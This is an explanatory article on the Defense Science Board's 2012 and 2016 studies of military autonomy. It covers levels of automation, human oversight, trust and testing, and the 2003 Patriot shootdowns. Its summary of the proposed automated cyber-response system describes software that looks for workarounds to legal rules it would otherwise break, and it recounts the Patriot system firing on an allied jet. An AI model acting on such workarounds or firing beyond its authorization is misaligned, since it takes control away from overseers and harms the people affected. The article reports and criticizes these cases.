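# The Defense Science Board's studies of autonomy (2012 and 2016)

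## The Board, its two studies and the scales they inherited

The Defense Science Board was a committee of outside scientists, engineers, executives and retired officers who advised the United States Department of Defense on technical questions. It published two studies of autonomy in military systems. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) defined autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. A drone that flies home by itself when it loses its radio link is autonomous in that respect, even if a pilot on the ground controls everything else. The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) separated autonomy in software from autonomy in physical machines.

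Both studies address how people and computers should divide a job, a question engineers had been answering with numbered scales since the 1970s. Much of the 2012 study criticizes how the military had used those scales.

### An adviser without authority

The Defense Science Board's sixtieth-anniversary booklet lists members from 1956 onward. The Board worked under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs panels of outsiders who advise federal agencies. Such a panel can recommend changes, but it cannot cancel programs or reallocate funds. Both autonomy reports carry a notice that their conclusions "do not necessarily represent the official position" of the Department of Defense. The 2012 report's recommendation that the Pentagon abandon levels of autonomy therefore has no force until an official acts on it, and evidence that anyone did has to come from later documents.

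The Board no longer exists in that form. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the removal of all members of the advisory boards his department had just reviewed, on the ground that it needed "fresh thinking" (Maher 2025, *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members*). Raw Story's *'Bold changes'* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that named the Defense Science Board among them. On 29 January 2026 Hegseth approved a merger with a younger panel, the Defense Innovation Board. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, presented the merger as a remedy for "indecisive overlapping groups" in *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). The following month, a Federal Register notice, *Establishment of Department of War Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), said the department would terminate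 the two old boards once the new one existed.

The new board has the same kind of standing as the old one. Under the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board's *Charter* (2026), filed on 25 February, the under secretary for research and engineering "may act upon" its advice. The charter allows up to 40 members and lapses after two years unless the Department of War renews it. The department says a second round of appointments brought the membership to 33. It gave the board its first work, on a missile test site in the Pacific and on how the department delivers software. The board lists Milan Nikolich as its chair.

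### What the Pentagon asked for

The first study began with a memo of 29 March 2010 from the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, the official in charge of buying weapons. The memo named as co-chairs Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, which has long worked on guidance systems. Their task force included computer scientists, retired generals and admirals, and employees of Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems, all of which sell to the military. It also included David Woods of Ohio State University, who studies how people and automation fail together. The report's bibliography lists at least eleven works that Woods wrote or co-wrote, which partly explains why a study of unmanned vehicles devotes so much space to their operators.

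The task force finished gathering information in October 2011. Murphy and Shields presented the work in June 2012, in *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (2012), and the Board forwarded the final report to the under secretary on 19 July. The report became public some weeks later. *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012), a September post from the Federation of American Scientists, described it as "released last week".

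The Pentagon commissioned the second study in November 2014. Its chairs were Ruth David, a former head of science and technology at the CIA, and Paul Nielsen, a retired Air Force major general who then directed the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They stopped gathering information in August 2015, and the report is dated June 2016. Inside Defense (2016) at first dated it 1 August, then issued a correction saying that this was the date of a covering memo from Frank Kendall, the acquisition chief. The report came out later that month, and C4ISRNET (2016), a trade publication, covered it on 24 August.

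Both groups were asked how the military could make more use of autonomy, not whether it should. Under the 2010 memo, the first was to help the Department "take maximum practical advantage" of advances in the field, find openings for "more aggressive application", and deliver a plan for realizing autonomy's battlefield potential "as rapidly and efficiently as possible". The second was to identify obstacles to "greater operational use of autonomy across all warfighting domains", according to the charge Zenko quoted in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems* on the day the study was released.

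The 2012 finding that the military was underusing autonomy deserves some skepticism, because the memo invited that kind of finding and several members worked for companies that stood to gain from it. Criticism of the Pentagon's own habits deserves less skepticism, but still some, because the memo also asked for "systemic barriers", including "failures of imagination", and for new vulnerabilities that an enemy might exploit. The criticism of levels of autonomy looks more like the task force's own idea, since the memo asked for a review of the services' plans but did not mention levels.

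### Ten levels for one decision

The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report reviewed how a person can operate an underwater vehicle and its mechanical arms from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank were interested in supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and steps in from time to time while a computer handles the control in between. To describe how the person and the computer divided the work, they drew up ten levels, from the person doing the whole job to the computer doing the whole job.

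Take a drone that is patrolling a road and spots a vehicle of the type its operator is looking for. The decision is whether to leave the patrol route and follow. Five of the ten levels, in paraphrase, would work out like this:

| Level | Division of the job | The drone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person may ignore | It offers "follow", "circle" and "carry on", and recommends "follow"; the operator chooses and flies |
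| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | It asks to follow, and waits |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in time to stop it | It announces that it will follow in thirty seconds, and goes unless the operator vetoes |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and must tell the person what it did | It follows, then reports |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the person | It may follow, and the operator may never hear of it |

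Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft, still presented the scale's ten levels eight years after the Board advised the Pentagon to drop them.

Up to level 4, the person still performs the action, while the computer does more and more of the thinking. From level 7 upward, the computer performs the action regardless, and the levels differ mostly in how much the person finds out. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for control, because the computer stops needing the operator's approval and instead acts unless the operator objects. If the operator is busy with another aircraft or the radio link drops, the drone stays on its route at level 5 but leaves it at level 6, even though the software that recognises the vehicle could be identical in both cases.

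Two common phrases mark roughly the same divide. With a *human in the loop*, the machine waits for a person's approval before it acts, as the drone does at level 5. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene, as at level 6, where the operator can veto the move beforehand or call the drone back once it has turned. Level 7 is harder to place. If the drone reports that it has begun to follow and the operator can still recall it, a person is on the loop in a useful sense. If it had fired a missile instead, the report would come too late for the operator to intervene. Whether the phrases apply therefore depends on how long an action takes and whether anyone can undo it, as well as on who starts it.

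The 2012 report traces the scale to Sheridan's "early work for the National Aeronautics and Space Administration", which seems to be wrong for the 1978 report. The catalogue record for that report lists an MIT laboratory and a contract, N00014-77-C-0256, and does not mention NASA. The contract's prefix suggests Navy funding, since *Man-Machine Communication in Remote Manipulation* (Chu, Crooks and Freedy, 1980) was prepared for the Office of Naval Research under a contract with the same opening digits. More directly, a report by the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a Navy laboratory that was building an underwater manipulator, names that office as the sponsor of Sheridan's research at MIT on supervisory control of undersea machines. The Board's footnote cites a 1992 textbook by Sheridan, not the 1978 report, so the Board may have taken the mistake from another source. The mistake does not affect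 the argument about levels, but later writers who credit NASA are probably repeating the Board.

### Four functions, each with its own level

A single number hides a good deal about the drone. Before it can follow anything it has to point a camera, recognise a vehicle in the picture, settle on a response and fly the new course, and a designer might automate some of these steps and leave others alone. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens dealt with this in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, a paper of 2000. They divided a task into four functions and let each have its own level, from low to high:

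- **Gathering information.** The drone sweeps its camera along the road without instructions. High.
- **Analysing it.** Software compares the image with stored types and reports a probable match. High.
- **Deciding.** The drone suggests following, and the operator chooses. Low to middling.
- **Acting.** Once the operator has chosen, the autopilot flies the pursuit. High.

No single level describes this aircraft well. An average of the four levels would be misleading, because the operator has authority only over the third function. If the designer raised only that function's level, so that the drone left its route unless the operator vetoed it, the operator's role would change completely even though the other three levels stayed the same.

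The paper also proposed a procedure for choosing the levels. A designer first picks the function to automate and a provisional level, then asks whether that choice lightens the operator's workload, whether the operator still understands the situation, and whether the operator grows complacent or loses the skill to take over. An operator who has seen the software identify the vehicle correctly a hundred times may not look closely the next time. The designer then considers the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action, adjusts the level, and repeats the evaluation. The procedure does not treat a higher level as better in itself. The level can also change while the system is running, so the drone might ask permission on a quiet patrol and take over more of the work when its operator is overloaded.

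### From vocabulary to roadmap

Military planners used numbered scales differently. A roadmap sets out what a service intends to build and by when, and the levels of a scale can serve as its milestones. For example, if a drone that asks permission today is at level 5, the plan might call for level 6 in five years and level 8 in ten. Engineers list the computer functions that each level needs, and the budget pays for those functions. The roadmap doesn't address whether an operator in charge of three other aircraft will notice a thirty-second warning.

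The Air Force Research Laboratory developed its own ten "autonomous control levels", which ran from remote guidance to fully autonomous swarms. The Pentagon's 2005 roadmap for unmanned aircraft plotted them against calendar years, with existing drones low on the chart and the goals above them. These levels have little in common with Sheridan and Verplank's except that there are ten of them. They grade what an aircraft or a group of aircraft can do, and do not include the operator.

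According to the 2012 task force, the habit was widespread by 2010. Its members heard briefings on an Air Force plan for unmanned aircraft that reached to 2047, a 25-year Army roadmap and a Marine Corps roadmap for ground vehicles. They reported that the services, "and even groups within a Service", were spending heavily on rival definitions of autonomy, and that most attempts to turn the ideas of the 1970s into development plans seemed to rest on popularised versions of Sheridan's work. They objected that planners had used a description of how a person and a computer share a job at a given moment as a specification for the machine. The task force did not say which plans it meant or give a figure for the spending, so we have only its word for the scale of the problem.

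## The 2012 report: why it rejected levels of autonomy

The Defense Science Board task force defined autonomy as something people delegate to a machine within set bounds, one capability at a time, whereas the planners' charts treated it as something a vehicle has more or less of. The capability can be as routine as choosing a route or rerouting a signal around a faulty part. Under this definition, people can say how autonomous a drone is only by listing what it does by itself. The task force traced the engineering sense of the word to the fly-ball governor, a pair of spinning weights that kept a steam engine at a steady speed.

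A program is limited by the information it has, the time available for computing, and the algorithms its designers gave it. The task force concluded that fully autonomous systems do not exist, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers. Even a soldier alone on watch follows orders and relies on a unit. The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who imagines a drone deciding by itself to go to war. But the task force also told commanders that people supervise every system "to some degree". That phrase covers both an operator who approves a drone's every turn and an officer who launched one six hours ago and has heard nothing since, two cases that levels of autonomy at least distinguish.

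### The objections

The task force ran its arguments against levels together, and they are not equally good.

The patrol drone discussed earlier illustrates the first argument. It does several things at once, with the work divided differently for each, so it has no single level of autonomy. This argument applies to any scheme that gives a whole vehicle one number, but not to the 2000 model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which rates each function separately.

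The division of work between operator and computer also changes during a mission. An operator may leave the flying to the computer on the way out, take over the camera above a town, and lose all control when the radio link drops. According to the Defense Science Board, levels imply that a class of vehicles can operate "at a specific level for the entire mission". The Air Force had not assumed this in its flight plan for 2009 to 2047, under which humans would "retain the ability to change the level of autonomy" to suit the type or phase of a mission (quoted by Rebecca Grant in Air & Space Forces Magazine, April 2014). But the objection still applies to setting a level for a given year, as in "level 6 by 2017", because no single level describes an aircraft whose level changes from one hour to the next.

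The third objection is that planners misread Sheridan's descriptive scale as meaning that each level is harder to build than the one below. The scale ranks who decides, which has little to do with engineering difficulty. A thermostat is near the top because it switches on the heating without asking or telling anyone, yet it costs a few dollars. A drone that could work out three sensible responses to an unexpected roadblock and recommend one would be at level 3, but would need far better software. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote Sheridan as making much the same point in 2018, when he explained that he never intended the levels as "a prescription for designing automation". Although he said this forty years after the scale appeared, this is still the best supported of the objections.

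That objection does not apply to the Air Force laboratory's control levels, which ranked capability from the start. They are more vulnerable to the fourth objection, that levels draw attention to the machine and away from the human-machine system. According to the task force, when a roadmap directs funding to computer functions, nobody plans for displays that would tell an operator what the drone is about to do and whether it is still serving the mission. The resulting design is brittle, working well in the conditions its designers expected and failing abruptly outside them. The service then assigns more people to compensate.

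Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani (2020), in *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems*, illustrate the first link in that chain. They imagined three versions of an underwater vehicle that has to visit several points despite currents and obstacles. One plans for itself, one shares the planning with an operator, and one is controlled entirely by the operator. They scored all three on three scales of capability. On a scale from the Draper Laboratory, James Shields's employer, the three versions scored the same, because the scale measures what the vehicle gets done, regardless of whether software or a person makes the decisions. The vehicles are hypothetical, but the flaw follows from how the scale is built. Sheridan's scale, which they left out of the scoring, would have separated the three easily because it ranks systems by who makes the decisions. The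 objection therefore applies more strongly to the planners' capability scales than to the scale the task force named.

The remaining steps in the task force's argument are less well supported. In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) also reject the belief that automation reduces the need for staff, because operators take on the extra work of monitoring it. This supports the task force's point about people, but it isn't evidence against levels of autonomy, because a machine designed without them would also need monitoring.

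Finally, the task force argued that talk of levels adds to fear, because a scale with a top level encourages commanders to imagine a machine with no people around it and to adopt an "us versus the computer" attitude. The task force offered no survey or interviews in support, and in one place said only that the effort to define autonomy "may be contributing" to such fears. It also reported that no unmanned system had formally completed operational testing before the military deployed it, which was a better reason for commanders to distrust these machines than the terms used to describe them.

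### Three ways of examining a design

The Defense Science Board proposed that designers examine a system from three perspectives instead of using levels of autonomy. It called this framework a candidate for the Pentagon to refine.

One view is by *cognitive echelon*, the rank of a user and the scope of that user's decisions. The vehicle operator steers and points sensors. A section leader plans for several vehicles and replans when something fails, and a mission commander judges the whole situation and prepares for contingencies. At each echelon, a person, the computer or both can perform a function. Suppose the patrol drone, which once needed its operator's approval to follow a car, now follows one unless the operator objects. The operator has one less decision to make, but the section leader must deal with a stretch of road that no camera covers, and the mission commander may care more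 about watching the road than following the car. A level assigned to the drone reflects only the change for the operator. The task force found that most existing autonomy served the lowest echelon, while staff higher up still matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand.

Another view divides the mission into phases. Before take-off, software can plan a route and people can set limits on what the drone may do alone. During the flight, the software can navigate and watch for signs that the plan is out of date. Afterward, it can land the drone and sort the data. A commander could use this view to let the drone follow cars only in the last hour of a patrol, when another aircraft is on its way to cover the road. The task force thought that most of the effort so far had gone into the uneventful middle of missions.

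The remaining view covers five *trade spaces*, pairs of goals that a design must balance. The task force compared autonomy to air in a balloon. It expands what a system can do, but ignoring any of the five trade spaces can pop the balloon. The report's short list swaps the descriptions of "impact" and "perspectives", so the table here follows the report's fuller list and adds an example from the road patrol.

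| Trade space | Goals to balance | Risk if the balance is wrong | On the road patrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Best results in expected conditions; resilience in unexpected ones | Brittleness | Software tuned to dry roads misses cars after snowfall |
| Plans | Efficiency; thoroughness | Sticking to a wrong plan | The drone keeps to its route after the convoy it protects has turned off |
| Impact | Centralized action; distributed action | High cost of coordination | Four drones follow one car, and staff have to sort them out |
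| Perspectives | Local view; global view | Too much data, slower decisions | Everyone watches a close-up of one car and misses a second |
| Responsibility | Short-term goals; long-term goals | Breakdown in collaboration | The drone follows a car until it lacks the fuel to finish its patrol |

These are good questions, and knowing a system's level of autonomy doesn't answer them. However, they are hard to put in a contract. A buyer can check whether a drone waits for approval more easily than whether it is brittle. The task force called for "a formal measure of brittleness", which suggests that it did not have one.

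### The Predator's numbers

The task force illustrated the trade spaces with figures from the military's drones. Planners had expected to fly 20 orbits, each a patrol position that aircraft take turns to fill. Demand rose to 85 orbits, around the clock, as the job grew from reconnaissance and finding targets to continuous coverage of whole areas. The Defense Science Board reported that it was "not uncommon" for 170 people to support a single orbit. If all 85 had needed that many, the total would have been 14,450 people, compared with 3,400 for the original 20. The Predator collected so much data that the number of analysts rose by 30 percent, yet only 5 percent of that data reached soldiers on foot.

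Suppose the road-patrol drone was part of this fleet. It asks permission before following a car whether the fleet flies 20 orbits or 85, so its level of autonomy is the same in both cases. A planner who knew only that level could not have predicted the shortage of analysts or noticed that a platoon beside the road never received the video. To that extent, the example supports the task force's argument against levels.

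The Predator example does not show that levels of autonomy caused the problems. More than quadrupling the number of patrols would have taken many more people whatever scale the planners had used. The task force gave no earlier figure for staff per patrol, so readers can't tell whether the ratio got worse, and it did not compare the Predator with an aircraft designed another way. Elsewhere it blamed the rush to get drones into combat before anyone had worked out how to use them or train their crews. The 5 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because most surveillance video shows nothing of interest and the task force did not estimate how much of it a soldier could have used.

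The task force also estimated that the Predator's operating costs could fall by 30 percent if the aircraft took off and landed by itself. It made a similar case for automating small drones, each of which needed two soldiers, one to fly it and one to watch the video. It argued that with existing software, one part-time operator could run several of them. Both proposals would raise the autonomy level of particular functions, which the task force accepted even though it rejected the scale of levels.

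### The case for levels

The best evidence for keeping levels came in 2014, two years after the report, when Linda Onnasch and colleagues, including Wickens, published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. In each experiment, people did a task with at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it automated a later step, such as choosing an action as well as analyzing information, or if it did more within the same step. For each experiment, the researchers calculated Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if more automation always went with better performance, −1 if it always went with worse performance, and 0 if there was no pattern. They then averaged the values across experiments.

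When the automation worked, performance rose with the degree of automation, with an average of 0.51 across 16 experiments. When it broke down and people had to do the job by hand, performance fell as the degree of automation rose, with an average of −0.34 across nine experiments. People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall, though less consistently. The trade-off looked sharpest in six experiments that crossed the line between analyzing information and choosing an action. On the patrol, this is the difference between "this is probably the car" and "I will follow it unless you object". These experiments averaged 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, but only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the second average is weak evidence.

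This finding is awkward for the task force, which had argued that levels distract designers from the human, because the degree of automation predicted how the human would perform. It also fits the task force's own fitness trade space, since more automation helped people in the expected case but hurt them in the unexpected one. Research on driving also suggests that the degree of automation matters to the human. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found the two systems markedly different for the driver, who has to keep watching the road with cruise control but can turn to other things in a highly automated car.

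Onnasch and colleagues could rank the systems in their meta-analysis only because no experiment compared heavy automation of an early step with light automation of a later one. They acknowledged that they could not have said which of those was more automated. This limit is central to the dispute, because a drone designer faces that choice all the time. Students were the participants in all but four of the experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in a complex workplace, and in 2020 they reported only weak evidence for the trade-off in the field. Wickens and others replied that the 2020 study had measurement problems and too little statistical power.

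Mica Endsley, who studies how operators keep track of a situation, defended levels in *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design* (2018). Her article was part of a debate in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* over doubts raised by David Kaber, who had developed a set of levels with her in the 1990s. Her main concern is what she calls the automation conundrum. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she writes that the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and be able to take over. To manage that problem, a designer has to decide how much of each function to automate, and she sees a level as a way of stating that decision.

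According to Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Endsley defends levels as useful but wants a broader model that also covers the interface and other design choices. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, likewise proposed simplifying some parts of the theory and elaborating others. In Kaber's summary, other contributors were harsher. Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying a system, and Naikar objected that levels show who does a task but not who else could do it.

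Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) had earlier published the fullest criticism of levels, *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They wrote it in response to the Board's report, which they praised, and added seven reasons of their own for dropping levels. One of the four co-authors, David Woods, had sat on the task force, so the article is better read as a continuation of the report than as an independent check on it. The article is also the source for the claim that the task force was unanimous.

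Their best argument is that levels do not always form an order. They distinguish self-sufficiency, which is what a machine can do unaided, from self-directedness, which is what people allow it to do. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than their controllers permitted, because the consequences of a mistake would have been so serious. If one patrol drone tracks cars very well but must ask before following them, and another tracks them badly but may follow them at will, neither is simply the more autonomous. Onnasch and colleagues had a version of this problem with the systems they could not rank.

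Bradshaw and colleagues also warn against assuming that a computer can take over one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. They are right. An operator who no longer flies the drone has to learn what the autopilot will do next, and much of what the experiments measured was this kind of change. Their complaint that levels give designers too little guidance is also fair, but it applies equally to the Board's framework, which gives designers questions to consider but no answers.

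The task force was right to reject single levels for whole vehicles and levels as dated milestones. But it went too far in telling the Pentagon to abandon levels altogether. When applied to one function at a time, they help predict what will happen to the operator when the machine fails. Kaber suggests using levels early in design to sketch who might do what, and more detailed methods later. In *Designing by Degree*, Van Tuijn and colleagues also keep levels as a shared language and pair them with diagrams of how people and machines on a team divide their roles.

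### What the Pentagon adopted

The clearest evidence of the report's influence inside the Pentagon is a March 2015 briefing, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), which names the 2012 report. Jon Bornstein led the Autonomy Community of Interest, a group that coordinated the military's autonomy research, with $149 million in the budget for fiscal year 2015. He opened with the Board's definition of autonomy, changing "programmed" boundaries to "specified" ones, and then listed the framework's three views. He added that neither the soldier nor the machine "is truly autonomous".

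Bornstein left the advice to abandon levels off the same slide. He grouped the research itself under machine perception and reasoning, human interaction, teams of machines, and testing, rather than by echelon, mission phase or trade space. He also still used the word "level", in two senses. On one slide he called for people and machines to "adjust the level of authority and decision-making" as the situation changed, which fits the Board's view of a mission. On another he described a robotics program that aimed at "greater levels of autonomous behavior", which is the sense the Board had rejected.

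Grant's 2014 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine shows how easily the recommendation could be overlooked. She summarized the Board's study as a search for the appropriate "cognitive level" at which humans and software should hand over control, and did not mention that it had told the Pentagon to stop using levels. The U.S. Air Force's own report, *Autonomous Horizons*, came closer to the Board's thinking. It warned that operators can lose track of what the automation is doing and that their trust may not match a system's reliability, and it called for a new approach to design because airmen would still have to work with these machines. Human-factors researchers had been giving the same warnings for decades, so the similarity alone does not show that the Air Force took them from the Board.

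## The 2016 study: software and physical autonomy, trust and decision speed

The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (Defense Science Board, 2016) defined autonomy more narrowly than the 2012 study. It kept the idea of delegation within set bounds, but it called a system that can only follow fixed rules automated rather than autonomous. An autonomous system must be able to "compose and select among different courses of action" to reach a goal, using what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. A drone that only follows a stored route home when it loses its radio link counted as autonomous in 2012, but it does not under the 2016 definition. It would qualify if it weighed its fuel against the weather and then chose between flying home, circling until the link came back and landing somewhere nearer.

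The new definition excludes thermostats, but it is hard to apply because all software follows rules at some level. The Defense Science Board did not always follow it. The Board described its swarms as autonomous "by assumption", but one of its ideas for them was a sea mine that follows a fixed rule, moving in a predetermined way if it detects another mine nearby and otherwise staying put. The Board also wrote of commercial products with "various levels of autonomy", four years after telling the Pentagon to stop using such levels.

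### Recommendations and robots

The Board divided intelligent systems into two categories. *Autonomy at rest* operates in software, such as planning or advisory systems, and *autonomy in motion* has a physical presence, such as robots and vehicles. The Board's main example was Amazon, which used both. Staff at a good bookshop knew what their regular customers liked, but an online shop had no such staff, so Amazon built software, a form of autonomy at rest, to recommend books based on customers' data. As the company began to sell other goods, its warehouses became a bottleneck, and in 2012 it bought Kiva Systems, which made mobile warehouse robots, a form of autonomy in motion. The Board printed a chart of Amazon's revenue over twenty years beside this account, but conceded that autonomy was not the only reason for the company's success.

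The distinction between software and physical autonomy broadened a subject that had mostly been about unmanned vehicles. At least four of the ten projects that the Board proposed run entirely in software, including one to search phones and laptops captured from an enemy. The distinction is based on where a system operates, not how much harm it can do. Planning software counts as "at rest", for example, but could lead to a strike on the wrong building by putting it on a target list.

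The 2012 task force had warned against separating vehicle autonomy from software autonomy. The Defense Science Board mostly heeded that warning in its 2016 study, although the study's terms seem to separate the two. It made the same recommendations on trust, testing and security for both categories. In one project that belongs to both, software aboard a drone the size of a business jet would analyse images in flight and decide which ones to transmit.

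The terms soon reached the Navy. A 2017 study by a Navy advisory committee, posted by the Office of Naval Research, opens with autonomy "both mobile and 'at rest'". The unusual phrase and its quotation marks suggest that the committee borrowed it, although the executive summary does not name the Board. Kevin Fall, who helped write the Navy study, had been deputy director of the Software Engineering Institute under Paul Nielsen, co-chair of the Board's study. Together, these details are good circumstantial evidence of influence, but not proof. According to ExecutiveGov's *DoD Instructs Defense Science Board to Convene Task Force on Autonomous Threats*, a later Board task force studied defences against "physical as well as digital" autonomous systems, which is the same division in other words.

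### Trust before and during use

The Board considered trust the core issue in wider adoption. It said designers have to make a system trustworthy for its intended missions and let people tell, while the system is running, whether it is still within its *envelope of competence*, the range of conditions in which people can rely on it to work as designed. The patrol drone whose software misses cars after snowfall has left that envelope. A warning that the software's matches have become less certain would then help the operator, but the drone's test results would not.

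The Defense Science Board listed six barriers to trust:

- The machine senses and reasons differently from its human teammates, so they may be working from different pictures of the same road.
- It may not notice a change in its own condition or surroundings, such as ice on a wing or false GPS signals from an enemy.
- People may be unable to observe, predict, direct or audit what it does.
- The person and the machine may have different goals. In some airliner accidents of the 1990s, the crew was trying to continue an approach while the flight computer was trying to abandon it.
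- A clumsy interface, such as pointing and clicking in an emergency, slows communication.
- A machine that learns changes after its testers have finished with it.

The third barrier contains the chapter's most practical advice, because a buyer could ask for each of its four properties in a contract.

| Property | What people need | On the road patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | To see what the machine is doing now | The screen shows that the drone is following a car and how much fuel it has |
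| Predictability | To know what it will do next | The map marks the point where it will turn back |
| Directability | To correct or stop it in time | The operator orders it back to the road, and it goes |
| Auditability | A permanent, readable record of its reasons | Investigators can find out why it took a farm truck for the wanted car |

These properties are not interchangeable. A perfect record is no use to an operator who has thirty seconds to stop a mistake.

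The Board aimed for *trust calibration*, which means matching people's reliance on a system to its reliability in the situation at hand. An operator who trusts the drone too much lets it follow the wrong car, while one who trusts it too little loses the right car by checking every match by hand. Calibration can therefore mean trusting a machine less, but some of the Board's recommendations aim only to increase trust. It told officials to "anticipate cultural objections" and asked every autonomous program for a communications plan to build public confidence. Such a plan can reasonably explain safety measures to the public, but it could also raise confidence in a system beyond what its reliability justifies.

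Software that learns makes calibration harder. Testers can compare an ordinary program's outputs with the right answers, and the results stay valid until someone changes the code. Learning software changes with the data it receives, and sometimes there is no single right answer to compare its output with. Suppose testers approve the drone's recognition software in March and it then learns from a summer of desert patrols. By September it may be better at recognising pickup trucks and worse at recognising vans, and nobody will have tested that version. An enemy could also drive decoys past the drone to train the software to misidentify vehicles.

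The Defense Science Board wanted testing to continue for as long as a system is in use, with frequent small releases and a way to return to an earlier version. It also suggested giving operators the machine's training history, similar to a soldier's service record. It proposed starting with logistics software, because experts can quickly judge whether a plan fills an order. That is a sensible but easy starting point, since results in combat are rarely so clear. For learning systems in general, the Board called for research, so lifelong evaluation was still largely a goal in 2016.

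### Permission to exceed the design

One diagram in the trust chapter shows the human on the loop in an unusual role. A human in the loop confirms normal actions and refuses any that fall outside the system's design limits or its expected situation, while a human on the loop may allow actions outside those limits to take advantage of new opportunities. Most accounts give the human on the loop a veto. In this diagram the person can also grant permission, and the machine has to wait for it, so the human is back in the loop in these cases.

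Whether this is wise depends on the kind of limit. If commanders have told the drone to stay within two kilometres of the road and the car drives three kilometres away, an operator can sensibly let it continue, because the drone flies just as well there. But if its software has never worked in a sandstorm, the operator's permission won't make it work in one. The Defense Science Board's diagram does not separate limits on what a machine may do from limits on what it can do, although the 2013 article on the "deadly myths" of autonomy, which the Board cited, did. A machine's assessment of the situation is also least reliable outside its tested range, so the operator has to decide with poorer information than usual.

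### Two kinds of speed

The Defense Science Board argued that "speed matters" in two ways. The first is decision speed, which means choosing and acting before an adversary can respond. As a civilian example, the Board cited the payment-card industry, whose software identifies fraudulent transactions within 10 milliseconds. The second is fielding speed, which means getting new technology into military use quickly. The Board wanted the time from concept to first use to be the main measure of a program's performance.

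How fast a system makes decisions doesn't determine how soon it should be fielded. The military may urgently need a planning tool that takes an hour to produce a plan, while a weapon that decides in two seconds may require years of testing. Planning an air operation often took several days, so software could save most of that time and still leave people an afternoon to review the result. Fielding a system quickly also leaves less time to test it carefully. The Board hoped that small, frequent releases would allow both, but the Navy study posted by the Office of Naval Research acknowledged that rapid upgrades create new problems for the people who have to verify a system.

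The Board's automated cyber-response project takes decision speed furthest. Zenko called it the most notable of the ten projects and put its cost at $50 million over two to three years, but the Board's estimate was $50 million *a year*, or $100 million to $150 million in all. It would work in roughly this order:

1. Lawyers and officials put the limits set by law and policy into a form that software can use.
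2. Sensors watch American networks, the attackers' networks and those of unwitting third parties whose computers the attackers are using.
3. When an attack begins, the software works out ways to stop it and ranks those that stay within the limits.
4. If a permitted option exists, the system can carry it out without waiting for a person.
5. If every option would break a rule, the system identifies the rule and looks for a workaround or requests a waiver.

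If an attacker is copying personnel files through a hospital's server abroad, the system may block that connection at once. If the attacker switches routes and only disabling the hospital's server would stop the copying, the system has to request approval, and the copying may be finished before an official reads the request. The Defense Science Board had justified the project by saying that sophisticated attacks move faster than people can decide. It conceded that this last step might not stop an imminent attack, but said it could prepare the system for the next one.

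A waiver therefore helps little during the attack that prompts it. It helps more in a campaign that lasts for weeks, because officials can settle the question before the attacker tries the same method again. The need to ask also protects the hospital, since the system does nothing to its server in the meantime. But after enough late requests, officials would be tempted to grant waivers in advance. People who could not see the attack would then have made the important decision months earlier, when they set the rules. Some rules are also much easier to encode than others. Software can check a list of forbidden countries, but deciding whether the harm to a hospital is proportionate takes judgment.

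The testing plan also had a gap, because the Board wanted to measure the system against past attacks even though it had just criticised existing defences for relying on behaviour defenders had already seen.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Operators of the Patriot air-defence system had already had to supervise it under time pressure. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. These modes correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members.

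John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's study of the human causes. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) reports that the system classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. Units then began keeping their launchers on standby, with the software still in automatic mode, so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

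The second look was a reasonable safeguard, but the system turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. In the 2016 study's terms, the system failed on predictability. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

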